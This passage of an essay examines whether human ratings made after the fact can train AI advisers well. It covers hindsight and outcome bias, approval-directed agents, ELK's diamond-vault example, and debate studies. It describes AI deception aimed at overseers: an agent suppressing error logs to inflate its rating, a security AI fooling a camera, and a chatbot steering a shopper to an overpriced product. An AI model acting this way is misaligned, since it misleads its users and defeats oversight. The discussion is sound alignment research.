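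Ratings given on the spot were still correlated with true utility among people who used the RLHS chatbot, but Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation among people who used the other chatbot. A likely explanation is that customers can judge advice reasonably well when the facts in it are true.

This is good evidence that hindsight can expose a misleading adviser, but the test made that easy. The customer's need was fixed in advance, so she did not have to decide whether 8K resolution was worth having, and her utility depended only on whether the product met that need and how much she had paid. The outcome also involved hardly any luck. A television's resolution is a fixed fact, and in most cases the chatbot had it in its table before the customer bought anything, so learning the outcome meant learning something the chatbot should have told her. Luck would matter much more if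 an honest adviser recommended a good television that happened to break in the first week.

People who didn't buy anything learned nothing new before their second rating, so they could not tell if a chatbot had wrongly talked them out of a good purchase.

### The past looks more predictable than it was

Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think that outcome was more likely all along. Research on this *hindsight bias* began with experiments the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975. He gave students short accounts of events they were unlikely to know about, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that started in 1814. One group estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Four other groups read the same account with an added sentence saying which outcome had occurred. Each group was told a different outcome, so most of these sentences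 were false.

Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind. In every one, people who believed an outcome had happened gave it a higher average probability than people who had not heard how the event ended. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points, and the odds roughly doubled. This belief also changed which facts seemed important. Readers who thought the British had won gave a lot of weight to the fact that the officers had learned caution from early defeats, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won considered it rather irrelevant.

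Some of this could be reasonable. Fischhoff accepted that a person who knows little about mountain warfare can learn something from who won. But in a second experiment, he asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and the average increase was still 9.2 points, which was not significantly smaller. In a third, he asked people to guess the answers of other students who had not heard the outcome, and the increase was 8.7 points. Learning from the outcome can't justify the increase in these two experiments, because both asked how someone who didn't know the outcome would answer.

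This is a problem for Christiano's suggestion that Hugh should rate which action was best given what was known beforehand. Hugh would have to do what Fischhoff's students were asked to do, and they mostly failed. Suppose a bridge has a 1 in 700 chance of collapsing, which would mean a loss of 1,000, and a detour means a loss of 1. The expected loss from crossing is about 1.43, so Arthur should take the detour. If the bridge holds and Hugh then halves his estimate of how likely a collapse was, he will put the expected loss at about 0.71 and say that crossing was the right choice beforehand. Hindsight bias has led him to favour the action that turned out best, although he was asked which was best on the evidence. The bridge holds 699 times out of 700, so an AI that predicts Hugh's most likely verdict will cross.

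These figures are invented, and the effect on a real judge might be smaller. Most people expect a bridge to hold, and Fischhoff found that expected outcomes changed people's estimates less than surprising ones did.

The size of the bias is also in dispute. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication and two failures:

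- Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found a clear effect. Its average size was d = 0.60, which means that the groups differed by 0.60 standard deviations.
- A replication by Pinto in 2024 found no significant difference between people who knew the outcome and people who didn't.
- Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, ran the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil. Their planned tests found no difference either, although an exploratory analysis of all the comparisons together gave a small effect of d = 0.12.

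*The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), an older review, combined 122 studies and found a small overall effect, with a correlation of 0.17, or a d of about 0.35 for two groups of equal size. The effect depended on how familiar people were with the task and on the kind of outcome information they received, and questions about almanac facts could produce unusually large effects. So the bias is probably real on average, but it would be wrong to assume that every judge doubles the odds they give to whatever happened.

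### Good decisions that turn out badly

Giving the judge the correct probabilities should prevent her from misremembering them, but she may still rate the same decision lower when it turns out badly. This is called *outcome bias*. Baron and Hershey (1988) tested for it in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* by giving people all the relevant information the decision maker had, including the probabilities.

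One case was about a 55-year-old man with chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. In one version of the story the operation succeeded, and in another the man died. If survivors live to 70 on average, he could expect 13.8 more years with the operation and 10 without it, so the decision to operate was equally good in both versions.

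Twenty students rated the decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) through 0 (operating and not operating are equally good) to 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite decision inexcusable). The average was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, a change from moderate approval to no preference. Over all the matched cases in the experiment, success raised the rating by an average of 0.70. The largest differences were for a physician's choice between two equally good diagnostic tests, which people rated more than a point lower if the treatment that followed failed.

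The effect did not appear in every case. When a physician ordered a test too inaccurate to affect the treatment, the ratings were nearly the same whether or not the patient was cured. People also gave both cases the same rating in 46% of the matched pairs, and many said they had remembered their earlier answers and repeated them.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, avoided the memory problem by showing each person only one version of the bypass case. With 692 participants, they found much larger effects than the original experiment did (d = 0.77 to 1.1). Even people who said the outcome should not count rated the decision higher after a success, with an effect of 0.64. Answers about whether most people would have made the same decision also varied with the outcome. This is the only replication in FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*,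 so the replication record for outcome bias is short, but it is better than the one for hindsight bias.

Outcome bias makes it harder to fix the 2026 forum post's definition of "best" by showing the judge the AI's evidence. An AI could explain that a bridge's vibrations imply a 5% chance of collapse, and the judge could fully accept that figure. But participants in the bypass experiment had an equally clear figure, and the outcome still affected their ratings.

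Baron and Hershey point out that a judge can reasonably use results as evidence when she doesn't know what the decision maker knew. This will often be the case when she is judging an AI that has more information than she does. Suppose she thinks the AI is equally likely to be careful, with failures in 5% of its decisions, or careless, with failures in 20%. After one failure, the probability that it is careless rises to 80%. One success lowers it only to about 46%, but 20 successes in a row lower it to about 3%. She can therefore learn a lot about the AI from a series of results, even if she can't follow its reasons. But she shouldn't mark down a decision for its result when she already knows the odds and agrees that it was a good bet.

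### Ratings that follow neither of Christiano's rules

Under Christiano's two remedies, a death should lower Hugh's rating enormously if he rates actions by how good or bad their results were, and not at all if he rates the choice by what was known beforehand. In the physician's bypass case, a death lowered the average rating by 0.9 points on a scale from −3 to 3, which fits neither rule.

This matters if an AI knows the risks better than the judge does. Suppose people go on giving the operation 0.85 after a success and −0.05 after a death, because nobody has told them that the risk is higher for this patient. If the true risk of death is p, the expected rating is:

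0.85(1 − p) − 0.05p = 0.85 − 0.9p

This stays above 0 until p reaches about 94%. An AI that chooses by expected rating would therefore recommend an operation that kills nine patients out of ten. But the operation gives the patient more years on average only if 15(1 − p) is more than 10, which means p must be below one third.

Real ratings would presumably fall once people noticed how many patients were dying. The example is also based on the answers of 20 students, who were rating the quality of a decision rather than trying to give an AI the right incentives. But it shows that ratings made afterwards won't automatically reflect the stakes. Raters need to know which of the two rules to follow and be able to follow it.

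### The results nobody sees

A year after the valve contract, the purchasing manager can look up how often her supplier delivered late. She can't do the same for the other two bidders, because they never delivered anything to her. To say which choice was actually best, she needs to know how all three would have turned out in that year's conditions, but she has seen only one and has to imagine the other two.

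Hindsight therefore corrects her opinion of the chosen supplier much more than her opinion of the others. She still judges the others by the kind of prediction she would have made a year earlier, and if the AI wrote the comparison of the bids, it may have supplied that prediction. She will be able to check an optimistic claim about the winner against the delivery records, but she may never have evidence that a claim about a losing supplier was unfairly harsh.

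In one simulation by Liang and colleagues, for example, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks and preferred to pay as little as possible. The chatbot's table showed two suitable machines, at $950 and $770. Although the chatbot had been trained with RLHS, it told her that only the $950 machine met her requirement. She bought it, and it had the racks, so she could not tell from the outcome that she had paid $180 too much. By the researchers' measure, her true utility was about 0.81 instead of 1.

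They attribute this to *partial hindsight*, in which the judge sees only the result of the customer's choice. They also tried *oracle hindsight*, in which the judge gets the full information, and in those training runs ratings became aligned with true utility. They could do this because they had a table of every product's features, but for most other decisions nobody has a record of what the alternatives would have led to.

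Precautions have a similar problem. If the AI takes the detour and nobody else crosses the bridge that day, Hugh sees only a longer journey and doesn't learn whether the bridge would have held. If the AI crosses and the bridge collapses, he can easily imagine a safe detour. Baron and Hershey suggest that bad outcomes make people think of options the decision maker might have considered, or information that might have helped. These points are just as valid after a good outcome, but people may not think of them then.

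Showing the judge what would have happened under the rejected option does not remove the effect of luck. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, people who judged decisions about monetary gambles rated the decision maker's thinking higher if the rejected option turned out badly than if it turned out well. A judge who sees the result of every option can compare them, but she also has to discount the luck in each one.

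Comparing many similar decisions is usually more informative. A company with 30 factories could use different suppliers at different sites and compare their records, which would give the manager evidence about what the other choices lead to. The sites would have to be similar, or the company could assign the suppliers at random so that one of them doesn't get all the easy deliveries. Such a comparison would not work for a decision the company makes only once, such as whether to merge with a competitor.

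### Language models as judges

Liang and colleagues used language models instead of people to provide the ratings for training, so it matters whether these models also let outcomes distort their judgement. Researchers have tested them for many other biases:

- *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) covers 12 biases, including preferences for longer answers and for answers that appeal to authority. It found that these are still common even in strong judges, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which several newer generations have since replaced. Neither hindsight bias nor outcome bias is on the list.
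- *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that models were more robust when they reasoned before answering. This held for every bias in the study, but again the study did not include these two.
- *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) puts seven language-model judges, among other systems, through an existing catalogue of biases. One of these is ignoring errors in the reasoning as long as the final result is correct. It is the closest of these biases to praising a reckless decision because it happened to work.

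Language models may also have a kind of hindsight that people don't. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) explains that a model's training data often contain both the original news and later articles about what happened next. If the data show that a company announced a loan and its share price then rose sharply, a model asked to forecast the effect of that announcement may repeat the outcome from memory. A model that rates an old decision could make the same mistake even if the developers remove the outcome from its instructions. Testing it on decisions made after its training data end would avoid this.

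Even a model free of these biases would reproduce them under the proposal in the 2026 forum post, because it is supposed to predict what people will say. If a death changes people's opinion of a good decision, an accurate prediction of their verdict has to include that change, so making the model better at prediction will reproduce the bias more faithfully.

### What reduces the biases

Telling people to ignore the outcome does not seem to stop it from affecting their judgement. Fischhoff's students tried to ignore it, but their estimates were still about 9 points too high. In the replication by Aiyer and colleagues, even people who thought outcomes shouldn't count were affected by them.

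Asking two separate questions may work better. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* describes an experiment in which people who knew the outcome estimated its probability twice, first from the point of view of hindsight and then from the point of view of foresight. Their average estimate fell from 58.85% to 49.22%, a reduction about as large as the usual hindsight bias. Fischhoff's participants gave only one set of estimates for each event, so they never had to distinguish what they thought now from what they would have thought before. The purchasing manager could answer both questions about each bid, and the AI could learn from the second answer.

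This may not carry over to language models. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) reports that asking models for several estimates does not consistently reduce their bias. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) favours withholding the biasing information from the model.

We can also hide the outcome from a human judge, but hiding all of it would lose the benefit of RLHS. If nobody tells the customer that her television lacks 8K resolution, she will go on believing the chatbot. It would be better to show her the facts that the adviser knew or could have known, and hide whatever depended on chance. She would learn the true resolution and that television model's usual failure rate, but not whether her own set broke down. This is fairly easy with televisions, but with a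 merger or a medical decision, people will disagree about what the adviser could have known, and seeing the outcome is likely to influence their views on that too.

The manager could also write down her estimates before the contract begins. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to predict the results of President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, and later asked them to recall their predictions. When people believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they actually had. A written record would prevent this, though it would not correct an estimate that was wrong to begin with.

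### When hindsight is a net gain

A simple calculation shows when waiting for the outcome is likely to help. Suppose an adviser makes a choice look better than it is, so ratings made on the spot are too high by h. Rating after the outcome is known removes this error but lets luck affect the rating. Let σ be the standard deviation of the luck in the outcome, and k the fraction of that luck that enters the judge's rating. Then k is 0 if the judge ignores luck completely and 1 if she rates purely by results.

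Over n similar decisions with independent luck, the expected squared error of the average hindsight rating is k²σ²/n. The squared error of the average rating on the spot remains h², because the exaggeration points in the same direction every time. Hindsight is therefore more accurate when:

n > k²σ²/h²

For the television's resolution, σ is practically 0, so hindsight is better even for a single purchase. For a bridge with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a loss of 1,000, σ is about 32. If k is 1 and h is 0.5, the results would become the better guide only after about 4,000 crossings. After 300 crossings, about three judges in four would have seen no collapse. A judge who had seen one and went by the results alone would put the risk at more than three times its true level.

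Training makes the comparison more favourable to hindsight in one respect, because a chatbot that learns from ratings on the spot can increase h by exaggerating more, but it can't use flattery to change an outcome such as whether a bridge collapses. However, the calculation assumes that the judge sees the relevant results, has a reasonable idea of the alternatives, and still wants the same things when she gives her verdict.

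These conditions are easiest to meet when the outcome comes quickly, the judge can see it, and luck plays little part in it. Good examples are checking whether a repair worked or whether a product has the promised feature. The valve supplier's delivery record is another, if the manager can compare it with other suppliers' records. The conditions are hard to meet when the risk is a rare disaster, because the judge will usually see only that nothing went wrong.

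## Actions people cannot assess even afterwards

When an AI is more capable than the person judging it, that person may be unable to tell whether an action was good even after seeing its result. A shopper, by contrast, knows what went wrong once she learns that her television lacks 8K resolution.

Christiano accepts a limit of this kind in his essay on Arbital. Arthur, the agent, takes the actions that Hugh, its overseer, would rate highest, so the less capable of the two limits how good the decisions can be. In his chess example, an ideal agent would make moves that are actually good, while an approval-directed agent makes the moves Hugh thinks are good. If Hugh is an ordinary club player, Arthur will pass over a brilliant sacrifice that Hugh would call a blunder. Arthur may also play worse than Hugh, because Hugh may overrate some moves he doesn't understand, and an agent that looks for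 high ratings may pick exactly those.

Hindsight allows better play in chess, because Hugh can see who won even if he can't follow the moves. An AI that predicts his verdict after the game can make the sacrifice if he will credit the sacrifice for the win. But he may not, because the result doesn't show which of forty moves decided the game. He could review the game and conclude that the sacrifice was a blunder and that Arthur won in spite of it.

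### How far the ceiling can rise

Christiano gives several reasons to expect decisions much better than Hugh's own. The imagined Hugh has extra time and help when he rates an action. He can also rate very small steps. In chess, he could rate Arthur's choice of which line of play to examine next, and the search would then determine the final move. If Arthur makes billions of these small choices every second and Hugh would have thought carefully about each one, the whole system can be much smarter than Hugh. Arthur can also advise Hugh on how to set up a better overseer, or act as the overseer of a more capable successor.

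A system built from small approved steps may make decisions too subtle for Hugh to understand, which Christiano calls "a feature, not a bug". He is right only if good steps reliably add up to a good decision. If Hugh misjudges one step in a thousand, and his mistakes are independent, a decision that takes 2,000 steps has an 86% chance of containing at least one mistake. Some mistakes will be harmless, but Hugh can't find the harmful ones by looking at a decision he doesn't understand.

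A real system would also have to use a learned copy of Hugh, based on what people have said so far. For example, an AI that designs molecular machines might consider a plan that relies on a physical effect nobody has discovered. A chemist today couldn't rate this plan because she wouldn't understand it, and neither could an accurate copy of her. Christiano's answer would be to let the copy think for longer. But the training data don't show what she would conclude after a century of study, so the AI would have to guess.

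Judging by results gets around part of this difficulty. The chemist can test whether a new filter removes lead from water without knowing how the filter works. But she can test only for the problems she thinks of. If the filter sheds a particle that no laboratory knows how to measure, she will still approve of the filter.

### When the judge sees only part of what happened

Even a judge who understands everything she sees may see too little. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what happens when an AI trained on human feedback observes the whole situation and the human observes only part of it. Let G be the true value of a course of events, and G_obs the value that the judge expects after seeing her part. She overestimates when G_obs is higher than G and underestimates when it is lower. Training on her feedback favours whatever has the highest average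 G_obs. Compared with the truly best behaviour, this can go wrong in two ways:

- *Deceptive inflation* means that the AI's behaviour looks better to the judge and she overestimates it by more on average. Hiding bad results is the obvious way to achieve this.
- *Overjustification* means that she underestimates the AI by less on average, but its behaviour is worse. The AI gives up real value to make a good impression.

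Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through the past week's work in great detail, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. Suppose that what the judge sees depends only on what happened, without random noise, and that the behaviour that looks best to her differs from the behaviour that is best. Lang and colleagues prove that an AI that behaves in the way that looks best must then show at least one of the two failures.

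One of their examples produces both. An AI installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1 to the user. It can stop there or also install CUDA, a software package that adds 10 to that value if it works and subtracts 5 if it fails. The AI can let the system log any errors or add a command that suppresses them, and the judge sees only the log. If CUDA fails, suppressing the errors subtracts 1 more.

A log that mentions only the driver has two possible explanations. Either the AI stopped after the driver, for a total of 1, or it tried to install CUDA and hid the failure, for a total of −5. A judge who thinks these equally likely values the short log at −2. If she sees an error message, she knows the total is −4. Hiding a failure therefore raises her estimate of the total from −4 to −2, while the true total falls from −4 to −5.

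The averages below follow from Lang and colleagues' formulas. In the first pair of columns, the installation works 50% of the time, and the judge thinks there is a 50% chance that a short log hides a failure. In the second pair, the installation works 10% of the time, and she puts that chance at 90%.

| What the AI does after the driver | True value (50%, 50%) | Value to the judge (50%, 50%) | True value (10%, 90%) | Value to the judge (10%, 90%) |
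|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |

With the first judge, the AI hides its errors, although logging them would be better. With the second, it should stop, but she would suspect a cover-up, so it attempts an installation that will probably fail in order to let her see the failure. Making the judge more suspicious fixes the first problem but causes the second. When CUDA is worth attempting, honest logging looks best to the judge only if she is more than 83% sure that a short log conceals a failure. Lang and colleagues trained simple agents on a simulated judge's choices, and in this example the agents switched from hiding errors to logging them at exactly the predicted level of suspicion.

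Waiting doesn't help this judge much. A week later she will discover that CUDA is missing, but she can't tell from that whether the AI stopped early or hid a failure.

If developers know what the judge believes when she sees each log, they could try to correct for what she can't see by using those beliefs to infer what she values from her choices. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small test cases. The agent learned the best behaviour in three of them, though they put one of those successes down to luck. It failed in the case where the AI hides its errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the AI suppressed errors, so developers can't tell from the judge's choices how she values each of those two kinds of success. In practice, developers would rarely know her beliefs as precisely as this requires. Lang and colleagues suggest that letting her ask the AI what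 had happened would help.

### Asking the AI what it knows

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the example of an AI that runs the security system of a vault containing a diamond. One part of the AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. People rate the predicted videos, a model learns to predict their ratings, and the AI carries out the actions whose video the model rates highest. Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or interfere with the camera. The video would look perfect, but the part of the AI that predicted it must in some sense have represented the trick to predict what the camera would show.

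The obvious solution is to train a *reporter*, an extra part of the model that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can write reliable training answers for simple cases in which they understand everything that happened. The hope is that the reporter will go on answering truthfully in cases they can't follow. However, two different reporters would fit the same training answers:

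- The *direct translator* takes what the predictor has worked out about the vault and puts it into human terms.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from watching the video and reading the list of actions.

Suppose people answered all 1,000 questions in the training set correctly. Both reporters then score 1,000. They differ only when the AI does something that people can't detect. If there is a fake on the pedestal, for example, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe. Careless labelling favours the wrong reporter. If people had got one of the 1,000 answers wrong, the human simulator would reproduce their mistake and still score 1,000, while the direct translator would score 999.

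More cameras would catch some tricks, but Christiano and colleagues don't want safety to depend on having more sensors than the AI can fool. Another idea is to favour reporters whose answers respond strongly to the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator doesn't need it. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a reporter uses the internal state only as a source of random numbers, to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible after watching the video. Its answers would vary a great deal with the internal state without being any more honest. Lang and colleagues still described the problem as unsolved in 2024.

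The proposal in the 2026 forum post has this problem because a model that predicts what people will say is a human simulator by design. If the owner will never have the diamond tested, the most accurate prediction is that she will say the AI protected it well. Under the proposal, the model must also define "best" by what it knows itself, which would require something like the direct translator. Training on ordinary questions and answers written by people can't ensure that the model becomes one.

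Judging in hindsight solves the problem whenever people later discover the truth. If the owner sells a fake diamond and the buyer's jeweller examines it, the owner will change her verdict, so an AI that expects the sale has a reason not to use a fake. But the AI has no such reason to avoid tricks that nobody will ever discover.

### Harm that never reaches the verdict

Harm can escape the judge's notice even when the AI hides nothing. Suppose an AI chooses a coolant that causes 20 extra cancers a year in a region where about 8,000 people a year would get the same cancer anyway. Chance alone moves the yearly total up or down by about 90, so nobody would notice the extra cases. Even if everything else stayed constant, it would take about 80 years for the accumulated excess to reach twice the chance variation over the same period. By then the coolant would have given 1,600 people cancer. A study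 comparing exposed and unexposed people could find the link sooner, but somebody would first have to suspect the coolant.

The manager who bought the coolant will say that it was cheap and kept the machines running. The cancers it causes never affect her verdict, so an AI that predicts her verdict correctly will recommend the coolant even if its own analysis shows the risk.

Slow harm is easier to trace in principle, but a verdict given after one year misses harm that appears in the thirtieth. If people gave their verdict after thirty years, it could include that harm, but developers would have to wait thirty years for the first real one. Until then, the AI would have to predict these verdicts from other evidence.

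Sometimes the harm comes from many decisions combined. A thousand companies might each let an AI choose a valve supplier, and all end up with the same excellent one. Each purchasing manager would be satisfied with their own company's choice, but none would be judging the combined effect. If the supplier's factory burned down and the whole industry stopped, the managers would blame the fire, although the damage was so great only because they had all made the same choice.

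Developers could ask the AI to predict the verdict of a judge who knows everything the AI knows, including the risk from the coolant. This is close to what Christiano had in mind for the imagined Hugh. But developers could check such a prediction only if the AI reported its knowledge honestly, so the problem of the vault remains.

### How much help from AI improves people's judgement

Researchers have proposed several ways for AI to help people judge what they can't judge alone. An AI critic can point out flaws in another AI's work. In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. The hope is that exposing a falsehood is easier than defending one. *Decomposition* breaks a hard question into parts that a person can check.

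Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate with 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether factual claims about the disease were true, before and after three rounds of discussion with AI systems that could cite sources. In some sessions, two systems argued opposite sides. In others, a single adviser argued for an answer the researchers had assigned at random. The single adviser resembles an AI that defends its own decision to the person judging it. When the adviser argued for the wrong answer to people who had started with the right one, only 49% were still right at the end.

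*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study, with 507 people across five experiments. The questions covered scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life. About half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each of which made three short arguments.

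| Study | Kind of help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate did better than a single adviser both times, but the 16-point gain in the larger study is less impressive than it looks, because people began below chance and ended less than 8 points above it. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing at random would give 50% accuracy on average. Carro and colleagues got a better result by combining several people's answers and giving more weight to the confident ones, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other made almost no further difference.

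Replacing the human judge with an AI gave mixed results. In the tests without added beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that drop was not statistically significant.

Fact-checking offers some of the most encouraging evidence. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people and an AI check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Individual people were right 75.1% of the time and the AI 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the majority vote of the human raters was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Leaving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and also showing people the search results and quotations the AI had found raised it to 91.3%.

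The results depended heavily on how the AI helped. When it also displayed its verdict, explanation and confidence, people relied on it too much. *Confirmation bias* (2025) likewise reports that it is hard to give useful help to judges who know that an AI is usually, but not always, right. Jain and colleagues' raters stopped benefiting even from the quotations once they had become better at the task. Jain and colleagues also mention CriticGPT, an AI critic that did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than the AI did alone.

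In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) looked for similar gains on 1,886 questions about specialist knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small model well behind the strongest ones of 2026. Combining its answers with human answers raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence did little to identify them.

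They then showed people the AI's two most likely answers to the questions on which it was least confident. This raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's own 37.7%. Most of the improvement came from people accepting correct suggestions, and their accuracy did not improve significantly where the AI was wrong. This is a bad sign for the proposal, because the judge is most useful when she catches the AI's mistakes.

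Decomposition helped with questions that divide into separate parts. It added 25 points on a set of questions about long texts and 10 on a set about facts, though only a few questions from each set were tested. It added nothing on any of the three deception tasks. Xu and colleagues think the sub-questions covered what a conversation was about but not whether the AI was behaving deceptively. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) leaves open which tasks can be divided without losing the purpose of the check.

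These experiments could measure accuracy only because the researchers already had the right answers. The hindsight judge needs help most when nobody has them, for example with a long research plan by an AI more capable than any person. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) concludes that it is unclear whether debate or decomposition works for such research tasks. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites some evidence that help becomes less effective as the AI grows stronger. In experiments with four oversight games, debate did best for a given skill gap between the overseer and the AI, but every method succeeded less often as the AI grew stronger.

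### Answers that come from reality

The 2026 forum post proposes to get past the limits of human knowledge by training the model on some questions that people can't answer. One of its examples is what the temperature will be in four months, which nobody knows when the model makes its prediction but everyone can find out later. The post suggests prediction markets as a source of such questions. According to the post, training on them should teach the model to predict reality rather than just repeat what people believe.

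This would help with much of what a judge gets wrong. A model trained on thousands of inspection records to forecast bridge failures may assess a bridge's condition more accurately than any inspector. But the records have to be accurate. Whether the camera will show a diamond can also be checked later, and a model can predict this perfectly even when the diamond is gone. Nobody records that the coolant caused the cancers, so the correct answer never becomes available.

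Even with better forecasts, the model is still predicting how people will judge an action in hindsight. It can correctly predict both that a bridge is unsafe and that inspectors who never find out will praise the decision to cross it.

In mathematics, a computer can do some of the checking that people would otherwise have to do. Suppose an AI writes 700 mathematics manuscripts, and 200 of them include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A reader can trust those proofs without following them, as long as each formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. Specialists would have to check the other 500 by hand, which would take one person about 19 years at two weeks per manuscript. If an AI wrote as many business strategies or laws, there would be a similar backlog, but no equivalent of Lean to reduce it.

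Some questions would remain even with perfect forecasts. The expected value of an action a adds up, over every possible outcome o, the probability of the outcome multiplied by how good it is:

V(a) = Σ P(o | a) × v(o)

Evidence from reality can correct the probabilities P(o | a), at least for actions that people have tried often enough, but it can't supply v(o). Hospital records can show that a treatment adds two years of life and causes constant pain, but not whether the two years are worth the pain. Nor can measurements determine how many people a city should delay each day by closing a road to prevent one death, or how much weight a farmer should give to a hen's suffering. A prediction market can pay out on whether a patient lives for five years, but somebody would have to ask the patient before it could pay out on whether those years were worth living.

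## Whether later approval shows that a choice was good

Suppose somebody does ask the patient whether the two extra years were worth the pain. He knows how the treatment went, he doesn't let luck affect his judgement, and he says he is glad he had it. An AI that predicted this answer would count it in favour of treating him, and it would probably be right. But people can also be glad of a bad choice, even when they know all the facts and have good reasons to be glad.

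### Glad of a choice that was wrong

The philosopher Elizabeth Harman's *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (2009) starts with a case where gladness is a good guide. Harman has to choose between working on a paper and going to a film. She knows that if she works, she will be glad the next day, and this helps her see that she should.

A girl of fourteen could reason in the same way about having a child. If she conceives now, she will find it much harder to get a good education, and she will be less able to look after a child than she would be in ten years. But she will love the child and be glad that he exists. She therefore concludes that she should conceive now, although almost everyone thinks she should wait.

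Her prediction is correct, and her later gladness is not a mistake. As an adult, she may see that her life would have gone much better if she had waited and still prefer what happened, because otherwise the child she loves would not exist. Harman considers this preference entirely reasonable. More information wouldn't change it, so this problem remains even for a judge who knows all the facts.

One explanation of what is wrong with the girl's reasoning is that she will be glad whatever she does. If she waits and has a different child in her twenties, she will love that child and be glad she waited. Harman agrees that this is a problem, but doesn't think it is the whole explanation. People who expect to be happy with either choice often say they can't go wrong, meaning that both choices are reasonable. But having a child at fourteen is still unreasonable, even though the girl would be glad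 of it.

Asking which choice someone would be more glad of doesn't help either. Harman describes Mary, who has four children and a career and barely makes ends meet. A fifth child would leave her and the other four considerably worse off. If Mary has the child anyway, she will love it so much that she can't bear the thought of it not existing. If she doesn't, she will be mildly pleased that she was sensible. An AI that chose the action with the highest expected approval would therefore recommend having the fifth child.

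Harman traces the mistake to a principle she calls *Reflection for Desires*. Under this principle, if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, and won't be worse informed or a worse judge of value by then, you should have that preference now. A similar principle is plausible for beliefs, because beliefs are supposed to be true, and the truth about a given matter doesn't change in the meantime. But what people can reasonably prefer depends partly on whom they love. The girl doesn't yet love the child, so she doesn't yet have the reason that will make her glad.

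Gladness is therefore evidence that a choice was good, but other facts can cancel that evidence, and Harman lists some of them. The gladness may be unreasonable or based on misleading evidence, and an informed judge would avoid both. It may also come from love for someone, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become, and knowing more about the outcome doesn't remove either of these. These last two matter a great deal for decisions about children, marriage, careers and emigration, but hardly at all when a firm buys valves, because the contract doesn't create personal attachments.

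An AI could use a stricter test and recommend an action only if the person would be glad to have taken it and would regret not taking it. None of Harman's examples count against this test, because it doesn't apply when people would be glad either way. She leaves open whether the test is always right. It would fail if people could reasonably regret a choice that was best in every way they should care about.

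### Why attachment rules out regret

In *Replies*, the philosopher R. Jay Wallace summarises and defends the account of regret in his 2013 book, *The View from Here*. He argues that the love and commitment that give a life meaning involve *unconditional affirmation* of their object. This affirmation extends back to whatever the object needed in order to exist, which Wallace calls the *affirmation dynamic*. A mother who affirms her child in this way can't also have *all-in regret* about conceiving, where all-in regret means that she would choose differently if she could go back. She may still find the memory of the decision painful.

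Not all gratitude works this way. Thomas Nagel's review of *The View from Here* in the London Review of Books quotes Wallace's example of a parent whose carelessness causes a fire. The parent admires the firefighter who rescues the children but still deeply regrets the carelessness, because it would have been much better if there had been no fire and no rescue.

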